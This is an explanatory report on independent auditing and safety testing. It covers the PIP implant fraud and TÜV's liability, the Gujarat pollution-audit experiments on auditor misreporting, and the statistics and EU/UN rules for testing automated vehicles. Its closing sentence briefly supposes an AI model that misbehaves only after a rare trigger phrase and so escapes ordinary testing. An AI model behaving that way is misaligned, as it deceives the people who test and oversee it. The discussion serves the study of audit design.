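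### What the French regulator found, and when

In 2009 the French agency for the safety of health products, AFSSAPS, received information about possible problems with PIP's implants. It inspected the company on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a gel other than NuSil's. PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month. In 2016 a court convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

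The French health ministry and several foreign authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen put the number of women with PIP implants at hundreds of thousands worldwide. Olivier Aumaître, a lawyer for a victims' association, put it at 400,000, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*. Nobody has an exact count, partly because many countries had no adequate register of implants. Because the filling was random, a woman could find out which gel she had only by having the implant taken out.

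AFSSAPS had several advantages over TÜV. Doctors and manufacturers reported ruptured implants to the authorities, and the rules did not require that notified bodies receive these reports. AFSSAPS also had its own legal power to enter the factory and could take the product off the market. PIP had not hired AFSSAPS and could not replace it with another regulator. It is hard to tell how much this last advantage mattered, because the French courts based TÜV's liability on what its auditors overlooked and did not need to show that its fees had influenced the auditors. The difference in powers of entry was smaller than it seems, because the directive allowed TÜV to visit unannounced and carry out tests, though it did not do so at PIP.

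The regulator was also slow, as PIP had been using the wrong gel for more than seven years by the time of the inspection. The authorities had suspended this type of PIP implant in December 2000, then lifted the suspension four months later after examining documents that PIP supplied. Investigators dated the start of the fraud to after this decision, so the documents may have been accurate, but officials too had relied on the manufacturer's paperwork.

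Complaints also gave no early warning. TÜV's lawyers cited an official French report that put the cumulative rupture rate of PIP's gel implants at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers' implants. The rate rose noticeably only at the end of 2009. AFSSAPS's injury data became useful once implants began to fail in unusual numbers, after surgeons had been fitting them for years.

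### Did the auditor have a duty to look?

Since PIP was insolvent, many women sued TÜV instead. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. TÜV maintained that its job had always been to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015).

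The German courts initially agreed with TÜV. An appeal court held that certification was meant to let products onto the market, not to protect patients. It also considered announced visits enough unless something suggested improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

In *Schmitt* (case C-219/15), decided on 16 February 2017, the First Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the maker's business records. But it rejected the argument that using these powers was entirely optional. A notified body had to exercise due diligence, and if there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that a notified body's work was meant to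 protect patients, but it left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

The best evidence against PIP was in its purchasing records, but an auditor had no general duty to read them until it had evidence of a problem. The French courts avoided this circularity because TÜV's auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The German case had proceeded on the basis that TÜV never inspected business records, whereas the French judges could ask what a careful auditor would have noticed in records that TÜV's own staff admitted checking.

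TÜV replied that the comparison was more complicated than it sounded. PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant, including other NuSil silicones, so an auditor would have had to isolate the right gel, count the right implants and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. That would reasonably explain missing a shortfall of a tenth, but it is much less convincing for a year with 20,000 implants and no purchases of that gel. The Cour de cassation accepted that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. It also accepted the lower court's finding that such a visit would have exposed the fraud, since employees hid the unapproved gel only after receiving notice. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed that something else was in the implants.

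The French reasoning gives auditors an incentive not to open the purchasing records. An auditor who opens them becomes responsible for what they contain, while one who never does can more easily say that nothing aroused suspicion. A clear duty to make the comparison would remove that incentive.

### The French rulings

The French litigation ran through several groups of claimants, and the courts did not all reach the same result.

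| Date | Court | Result for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Appeal court | Not liable, reversing the 2013 ruling |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling overturned and case sent to Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not liable |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable, in a case that began separately |
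| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable for a limited period |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Liability upheld in the Aix-en-Provence case, damages reopened |
| January and June 2024 | Cour de cassation | Certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced or targeted inspections |

In February 2021, the Aix-en-Provence court accepted claims from 13,456 women. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not prove that they had received the implant model that TÜV certified, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each successful claimant. In the separate Paris case, women received provisional damages of €3,000 or €6,000, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

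The courts then had to decide when the auditor's failure began. The Aix-en-Provence court had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001. In 2023 the Cour de cassation found this contradictory, because the fraud started in late 2002 and the discrepancy that TÜV should have noticed was present at its audit of 24 to 26 November 2004. It sent the question of damages to the Lyon appeal court but left the finding of liability in place. The Paris court had chosen a later date, September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP le certificateur TÜV à nouveau condamné*. A woman's chance of compensation could therefore depend on the year of her operation as well as on what was in her implants.

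The Cour de cassation took broadly the same position on certifiers in two rulings, on 31 January and 5 June 2024. These are the most recent rulings that Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) cites on the question. In France, at least, a manufacturer's fraud does not automatically excuse its certifier if a proper inspection would have uncovered the fraud.

### Surprise visits, and a proposal to make fewer of them

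In September 2013, before the courts had settled who was liable, the European Commission responded to the scandal by recommending that notified bodies make unannounced audits and test products in connection with them. The recommendation created no new rights or obligations (text in the legal database Lexaris). In 2014 the notified bodies agreed on guidance for the tests, which their association published (Team-NB, 2015). The guidance called for visits that makers could not predict but that took account of a device's risk class and the results of earlier inspections.

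The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation made unannounced audits compulsory. Annex IX requires at least one every five years, including tests on a sample of devices. For the highest-risk devices, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of essential materials matches the number of finished products. TÜV had described this comparison as too complex for a routine audit. If auditors had made only the minimum number of surprise visits, PIP would still have faced at least one during its fraud, though possibly not until late 2007.

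There is little public evidence on how consistently notified bodies carry out these visits or how often they find a substituted material. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* reports that companies have complained to the Commission about a different check, the yearly sampling of technical documents across their product ranges, which they consider a lot of work for no obvious gain in safety. The complaints suggest that the document checks are taking place, but they aren't evidence either way on whether auditors are testing devices from the production line.

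In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the audit rules. Notified bodies would carry out unannounced audits only "for-cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). They would carry out routine surveillance audits once every two years and could replace some site visits with remote audits, according to Arthur Cox's *MDR IVDR Overview of the Commission's December 2025 Proposed Amendments*.

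The manufacturers' association MedTech Europe (2026) argues that less routine sampling would free auditors to focus on companies with poor compliance records and devices with warning signs. That is a sensible use of limited time, but those criteria could easily have missed PIP, because TÜV had repeatedly renewed the company's certificates and the implants' rupture rate looked normal until late 2009. The notified bodies warned the European Parliament and member states in an open letter that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced production checks, as their trade association reported in TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* in July 2026. Notified bodies also have a commercial interest in the outcome, because they earn money from audits, but PIP's history supports their objection.

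The Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text. It is still unclear how auditors would learn that they had cause for a surprise visit. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported in 2026 that a trade group has asked for notified bodies to have access to Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, so that they can target their checks by risk.

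## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: what changes when firms stop choosing and paying them

The PIP litigation left open whether TÜV Rheinland's fees had made its auditors less careful, and a single case could hardly have settled the question. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that measured what happens when auditors depend on the companies they check. The pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, let the four economists change the auditing arrangement for about half the plants in a sample and leave it unchanged for the rest. They found that auditors working for the plants reported false readings on a large scale. Most of the false reporting stopped when the plants no longer chose or paid the auditors and someone else repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

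### How the plants hired their auditors

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because the state regulator's inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant in the study had to hire a certified private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB).

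The court had foreseen the conflict of interest and set rules to limit it. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the plant still chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. An auditor who found a chimney emitting twice the legal limit would probably lose the client by reporting it. Writing down a lower number carried only a small risk of decertification, since hardly anyone checked.

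The low price of audits suggests that some auditors took no measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 per audit, at the study's rate of 50 rupees to the dollar. The economists estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Regulators, auditors and plants all told them that the reports were unreliable, and GPCB's review of the reports was mostly a formality. The industry went to court to have the requirement abolished, arguing that GPCB never followed up on the audits, but lost.

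### The new arrangement

The economists drew lots among 633 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, then removed ineligible plants from both groups by the same criteria. That left 233 plants under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
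- A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the average cost of the work with a small margin.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The economists called these visits *backchecks*. The colleges' own certification was for a different class of plant, so none of the plants they visited could become their client.
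- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges made unannounced backchecks at a sample of plants still under the old rules. The economists did not share these results with GPCB or use them to set anyone's pay. They could now compare auditors' figures with independent ones for the same chimney or outlet under both sets of rules.

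### Too many readings just under the limit

The clearest evidence came from particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. When the colleges measured, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

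Accurate readings can bunch just below a limit, because plants may spend only enough on filters to comply, or a regulator friendly to industry may have set the limit where most plants can barely meet it. In either case the backchecks would have bunched too, but they were widely scattered. Some were far lower than the auditors' figures, although no plant gains from looking dirtier than it is. Duflo and colleagues suggest that inventing a figure slightly under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a clean chimney.

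Advance notice could explain part of the gap. The plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the college was, so some may have run their filters properly for the day, much as PIP's staff hid the wrong gel before an audit. An honest auditor would then have recorded a low reading. But advance notice is unlikely to explain why nearly three-quarters of the chimneys had readings in the same narrow band. Auditors under the new rules also came by appointment, and their readings were much closer to the backchecks.

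The table compares the two arrangements at the end of the second year. The rows for all pollutants, five in water and three in air, are approximate and come from Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old rules: auditor | Old rules: backcheck | New rules: auditor | New rules: backcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
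| All pollutants at 75–100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| All pollutants within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old rules, auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points. The new rules cut that by 23 points, or roughly 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 31 points. Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and reweighting the data to allow for this lowered the estimated cut to 19 points. Under the new rules, 39% of particulate readings still fell in the suspicious band, which shows that some misreporting continued.

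In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had hired them (standard error 2.2 points). The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the economists surveyed pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. On average, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to about twice the estimate. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution.

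A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the economists capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only just distinguishable from zero. They argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and had high readings on other occasions.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error just as large. Pollution could fall without bringing many more readings within the limit, because many plants discharged far more than the limits allowed. For organic pollution in wastewater, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and the average at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment was 191. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations there would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which would still leave the average plant far above the limit.

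GPCB's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, GPCB threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Moderate polluters therefore had little to fear from an honest report, while extreme polluters risked being shut down.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the figures depend on strong assumptions and count only part of the cost of cutting pollution.

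### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment measured the combined effect of randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally and backchecking their work, with accuracy pay added in the second year. It cannot properly separate the effects of these changes. Every plant under the new rules was subject to all of them, because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately.

There is some evidence on the individual parts of the reform. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations (standard error 0.09) when accuracy pay began, with no similar rise under the old rules. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect, but all auditors working under the new rules received it in the second year, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible. The evidence for the backchecks is weaker. Audit firms became more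 accurate at plants under the old rules, where they had previously had no reason to expect a check, after the colleges had recently checked one of their clients.

The higher fee alone probably would not have done much. It was about $420 above the going rate, but an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them would have spent roughly $520 more on travel, sampling and laboratory work. Without backchecks, it would have been more profitable to keep the extra money and continue inventing readings. Backchecks would also be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. These are economic arguments, not experimental results, but they give good reason to doubt that a regulator could get most of the benefit by copying only the cheapest part of the package.

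### Doubling the regulator's own inspections

The same team ran a second experiment at the same time, on GPCB's inspectors. Plants do not choose or pay these inspectors, so the conflict of interest in the audit market does not arise in the same form. The experiment doubled the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of plants (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, 481 plants received the extra inspections and 479 did not. Each plant in the first group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. GPCB's staff carried out the added inspections but had no say in which plants received them.

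Compliance rose only slightly, most likely because the added random visits found fewer extreme violators than the inspections GPCB chose for itself. When it chose, GPCB visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. A random visit usually found a plant that was clean or moderately over the limit, and GPCB rarely punished moderate violations severely.

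To estimate the value of GPCB's judgement, Duflo and colleagues modelled how it chose plants to inspect and fitted the model to data from the experiment. In the model, inspections that GPCB targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This ratio depends on the model because no group of plants received extra targeted visits. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* also suggests that targeting matters. It estimated by simulation that OSHA could avert 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects by choosing them according to predicted benefit.

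The two Gujarat experiments do not show that private auditors outperform government inspectors, because neither compared the two at the same plants. The audit experiment improved the accuracy of reports that plants already had to file, while the inspection experiment added visits without giving GPCB better information about which plants to inspect. Both also relied on GPCB's power to punish, without which an accurate report of high emissions would have had no consequences for the plant.

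The two experiments suggest that randomness works well for checking auditors, who should never know which reading someone will repeat, but is a poor way to find a few very dirty plants when the regulator already has some idea which they are. The 2018 analysis found, however, that GPCB often had poor information on individual plants and that better monitoring would cut emissions. Honest audits could supply some of the missing information, so the audit reform might well make government inspections more productive, though neither experiment tested the two together.

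### From the experiment to national rules

GPCB issued new audit guidelines in January 2015, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* by IGC, a research centre that helped fund the study. The guidelines provide for random assignment of auditors and random checks by independent technical staff, and they replace bargaining over fees with a central pool "and/or" fixed fees. If fees are fixed but there is no pool, plants may still pay their auditors directly. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, another funder, attributes the uptake partly to GPCB's role in the research, since the regulator had approved the reforms under study and worked on the study team.

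A permanent system would also need a lasting source of money. The researchers raised the funds for the experiment's pool themselves, according to the blog post *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017). A state would have to use its own budget or charge the plants, and it would need someone honest to run the lottery. Duflo and colleagues followed the auditors for only two years and acknowledge that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

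India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025, after publishing a draft in January 2024. A government-appointed agency certifies, registers and monitors the auditors, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that auditors are assigned to projects at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. By June 2026, the environment minister was also promoting third-party audits to curb illegal mining (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*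 (2026)).

### Fewer firms, fewer auditors and no agreed measurement

Gujarat suited the reform because it had hundreds of similar plants, dozens of audit firms and standard procedures for measuring each pollutant. The reform would be less effective if any of these were missing, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

In an industry with four manufacturers and three competent auditors, a lottery would still stop a manufacturer from dismissing an auditor over a bad report. But each auditor would expect to meet every manufacturer again within a few years, and might hope for consulting work or a job with one of them in the meantime. Where an auditor needs months to understand a client's business, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, which would also give auditor and client more time to become friendly. They note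 that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to protect, but recent American experience makes them doubt that this is enough without oversight. Misreporting would also be harder to detect statistically, because the economists needed 1,132 readings to see the bunching under the old rules, and four manufacturers would not produce a recognisable pattern.

A shortage of experts weakens the backchecks most. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use, and the colleges that checked their work were outside the audit market. If the same few specialists do both the audits and the backchecks, they will be checking people who will soon check their own work. The same problem arises in auditing artificial intelligence. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favoured having a regulator choose the auditors or a central fund pay them, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warned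 that excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could leave too few.

The lack of an agreed measurement would be harder to overcome. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods as the auditors did, so a large and consistent gap meant that somebody was misreporting. When two honest experts would use different methods and reach different answers, a gap is no longer evidence of dishonesty. Paying auditors for agreement would then reward them for guessing what the checker was going to write. Two matching results can also both miss the hazard, as with Volkswagen's cars.

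Random assignment and central payment could still be used for a hazard like that, because neither requires a number to compare. But the experiment did not test them without backchecks, and Duflo and colleagues expected that plants could then easily pay their auditors on the side.

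## Automated vehicles: how many tests a safety claim needs

An engineering college in Gujarat could check an auditor's figure for a chimney in one visit, but one visit is not enough to check the claim that a car drives itself more safely than a person would. The most important failure is a fatal crash, and human drivers have very few of those per mile. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night would probably go two years without a fatal crash, even if it were no safer than human drivers.

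In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government buys a few and tests them. European authorities check a vehicle before it goes on sale by running or witnessing tests and by auditing the manufacturer's written argument that the vehicle is safe.

### Buying the car from a dealer

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, an arrangement called *self-certification*, and no agency approves a new car before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some cars afterwards, and has done so since 1968, according to its *OVSC Mission*, last revised in 2013. Each year the agency selects vehicles, invites bids from dealers and buys the cars new, so that it gets what an ordinary customer would get. Independent laboratories run the tests under contract.

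Buying test cars from dealers is a simple defence against hand-picked samples. The maker does not know which car will be tested, so it cannot prepare a special one. It also does not handle the car between selection and testing, whereas makers that ship factory samples to UL do. But this only works for vehicles that are on sale. If a company builds robotaxis solely for its own ride service, a regulator that wants to test one has to ask the company for it.

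NHTSA publishes step-by-step instructions for its laboratories, and makers can use them to test their own cars. It warns makers not to rely on the instructions alone, because they may omit some of a standard's requirements or set milder conditions, and NHTSA can change them without notice. If a car fails, the maker may examine it, check the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. NHTSA can then investigate and press for a recall. If the maker does not announce a recall, NHTSA can hold a public hearing and formally find that the car does not comply.

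The US government can largely decide how much of this testing to do. The statute reproduced by omb.report requires a five-year testing plan, but the Secretary of Transportation sets the priorities and may change them at any time. The provision has no minimum like the EU's one test for every 40,000 new vehicles.

NHTSA can learn a good deal about a model's brakes by testing one car, because every car of that model has the same parts and should stop in about the same distance. The standards on the agency's 2013 list mostly concern such equipment, from brake hoses to roof strength, and none covers whether a car can drive itself.

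In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving, as Popa (2026) reported in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*. NHTSA will also set new procedures for testing how these vehicles brake, since technicians will have no pedal to press, according to Chemello (2026) in *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*. In a notice on its test procedures, NHTSA restated its policy that makers may certify a vehicle even if its design makes the official test impossible to run.

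Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was still developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA expects eventually to assess particular driving skills with objective, repeatable tests. For now, the main federal requirement is that manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the equipment standards.

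### How far a clean record goes

Automated driving is harder to test than brakes because a car may handle a situation well many times and then get it wrong. Statistics can show how much a run of successes proves.

Suppose that a vehicle fails with probability *p* on each trial, where a trial might be a mile of driving or one attempt at a junction. Suppose also that the trials are independent, so that one result does not change the chances of the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p only if a vehicle that failed at rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

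(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is about −p. The number of trials needed is therefore

n ≈ 3 / p

At 95% confidence, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that a vehicle's failure rate is below 1 in 100, and about three million to support a claim of below 1 in a million. The 95% means that a tester who always followed this rule would wrongly pass a vehicle exactly at the limit about one time in 20. It is not the probability that a particular car is safe.

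Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to road deaths. In 2013 the American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so p is 0.0000000109 per mile and 3/p is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, 24 hours a day, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Human drivers would average about three deaths over the same distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have a 5% chance of having none.

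A single death would raise the distance needed for the same claim to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that stronger claims need much more driving.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
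| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is calculated for cars that really are 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences take more miles to detect. To detect a 5% improvement in the death rate, a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years. A safe car's failure rate is also harder to measure than a dangerous car's, because the safe car has fewer failures to count.

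### A witnessed test of 100 scenarios

Suppose a witness watches an automated car complete 100 scenarios on a test track without a failure. With n = 100, the formula gives a bound of about 3%. The result is therefore consistent with a car that fails in one in 33 such scenarios, which would be alarming if they involved pedestrians stepping into the road.

A much better car might still be unacceptable. One that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing all 100 scenarios, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance. If the maker can repeat the whole set until the car completes it, the car with the 1% failure rate has a 75% chance of passing within three attempts, without any improvement. The witness therefore needs to know about every attempt.

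A witness makes the report of 100 runs without a failure more credible, but does not lower the 3% upper bound on the failure rate. If an outside laboratory ran another 100 scenarios without a failure, the combined bound would fall to about 1.5%. To lower it to one failure in 10,000, the manufacturer and the laboratory would together need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Even these bounds rest on assumptions that test tracks seldom satisfy:

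- The trials must be independent. A hundred runs past the same dummy in the same midday light are closer to one trial repeated 100 times, and they give almost no information about glare at sunset.
- The scenarios must be a random and representative sample of what the car will meet in service.
- The car must stay the same, as must the way people use it.

In a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini stressed that the system and its pattern of use must stay unchanged. He agreed with Kalra and Paddock that anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving will have to wait a long time to support a safety claim.

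### Europe's written argument for safety

Because test drives cannot show before launch whether an automated vehicle is safe, European and UN rules rely more on a *safety case*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the American law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The maker of a driverless shuttle might argue that it has identified the dangerous situations on the route, and that the shuttle handles each of them and stops safely if a sensor breaks. Test results, simulations and design analyses would support each part of the argument.

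*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for driverless vehicles that operate within a defined area, travel a fixed route between two points, or park themselves. The manufacturer must declare that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more risk than a human-driven vehicle in comparable service. It must also state the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as particular roads, speeds and weather.

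The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, then works through several checks:

1. It reads the maker's description of the system and can inspect the confidential hazard analysis, for instance at the maker's engineering offices.
2. It audits the maker's *safety management system*, the procedures for designing, testing and updating the vehicle and for dealing with incidents. A certificate for this system lasts at most three years.
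3. It uses spot checks to see whether the safety argument makes sense and whether the maker actually built what the documents describe.
4. It has selected functions tested on a track and checks the vehicle's general behaviour in real traffic.
5. It has faults simulated in individual components to see how the vehicle reacts.

The regulation also sets a minimum list of driving tests that the authority must run or witness. A vehicle is exempt from tests of scenarios outside its operational design domain, so a shuttle that never changes lanes does not need the lane-change test. The table lists the main tests.

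| Test | Where | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Track | At least five minutes, with a vehicle ahead swerving and another close alongside |
| Lane changing | Track | Merging into an occupied lane, with vehicles approaching from behind |
| Junctions and roundabouts | Road | Different rights of way, with and without other traffic |
| Traffic rules | Road | Speed signs, roadworks, crossings and instructions from an officer |
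| Blocked lane | Track | Stationary vehicles, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist at 15 km/h |
| Harmless object | Track | No hard braking for something like a manhole lid |
| Following | Track | A vehicle ahead that brakes sharply to a standstill |
| Cut-in | Track | Vehicles entering the lane at various speeds and distances |
| Cut-out | Track | An obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead swerves around it |

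Some pass marks come from simple physics. In the cut-in test, a car with belted passengers must avoid a collision if the time to impact is at least v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2. Here v is the difference in speed, β is a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, ρ is a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. If the vehicle cutting in is travelling 60 km/h slower, that comes to 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres.

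The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, and it may add scenarios. That makes these tests harder to prepare for than the fixed emissions cycle that Volkswagen's software recognised. Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for situations too dangerous to stage, but it cannot replace the physical tests.

A footnote in the regulation gives an indicative level of one death per ten million hours of operation for bringing a vehicle to market, though the manufacturer may choose a different measure if it can justify it. By the formula above, showing the footnote's level by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. The EU's small-series scheme, which exempts driverless vehicles from some ordinary approval rules, limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for ten hours a day, they would need about five and a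 half years to reach 30 million hours. The manufacturer therefore has to support the claim mainly by argument.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation that takes the same approach worldwide (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a parallel set of rules, adopted at the same time, that requires the maker to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

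The regulation, numbered 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Countries that apply these UN regulations recognise one another's approvals, so it matters whether their authorities judge safety cases to the same standard. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in the spring, and a revised version was due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they were not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

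A safety case can cover conditions that nobody tested, and it requires the maker to state its assumptions where others can challenge them. But the maker writes the argument, sets the acceptance criteria and produces most of the evidence, while the authority looks at samples. TÜV Rheinland also reviewed PIP's documents for years. The European rules require physical tests to guard against a similar failure, but a reviewer who starts from the maker's list of hazards may miss any that the maker missed.

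### Random driving and chosen scenarios

The test scenarios in the European list were chosen because they are dangerous, and a hundred random miles of driving would contain few of them. This makes them efficient at finding faults, much as Gujarat's inspectors found more extreme polluters when they chose which plants to inspect. But a car's pass rate on these scenarios does not give its accident rate, because the list does not reflect how often each scenario occurs on the road.

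A maker can use track results to estimate a collision rate per kilometre if it knows how often each situation occurs on the road. Suppose that vehicles cut in dangerously close once every 10,000 kilometres, and that the car handles 300 varied cut-ins on a track without a collision. If those 300 are typical of dangerous cut-ins, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, and the car should have fewer than one such collision per million kilometres. Encountering 300 dangerous cut-ins on ordinary roads would have taken about three million kilometres of driving.

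The reduction in testing depends on the estimate of how often cut-ins happen and on whether the track versions resemble real ones. It also applies to only one hazard, so the maker has to repeat the exercise for every other dangerous situation and add up the risks. The total leaves out any situation missing from the list. The EU therefore requires makers to derive further scenarios from traffic data and expert analysis, and to document how they did it. Random driving is also useful because it can reveal situations that nobody thought to list, though it finds rare ones slowly. An AI model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger phrase is similarly hard to test, since ordinary test questions may never contain the phrase.

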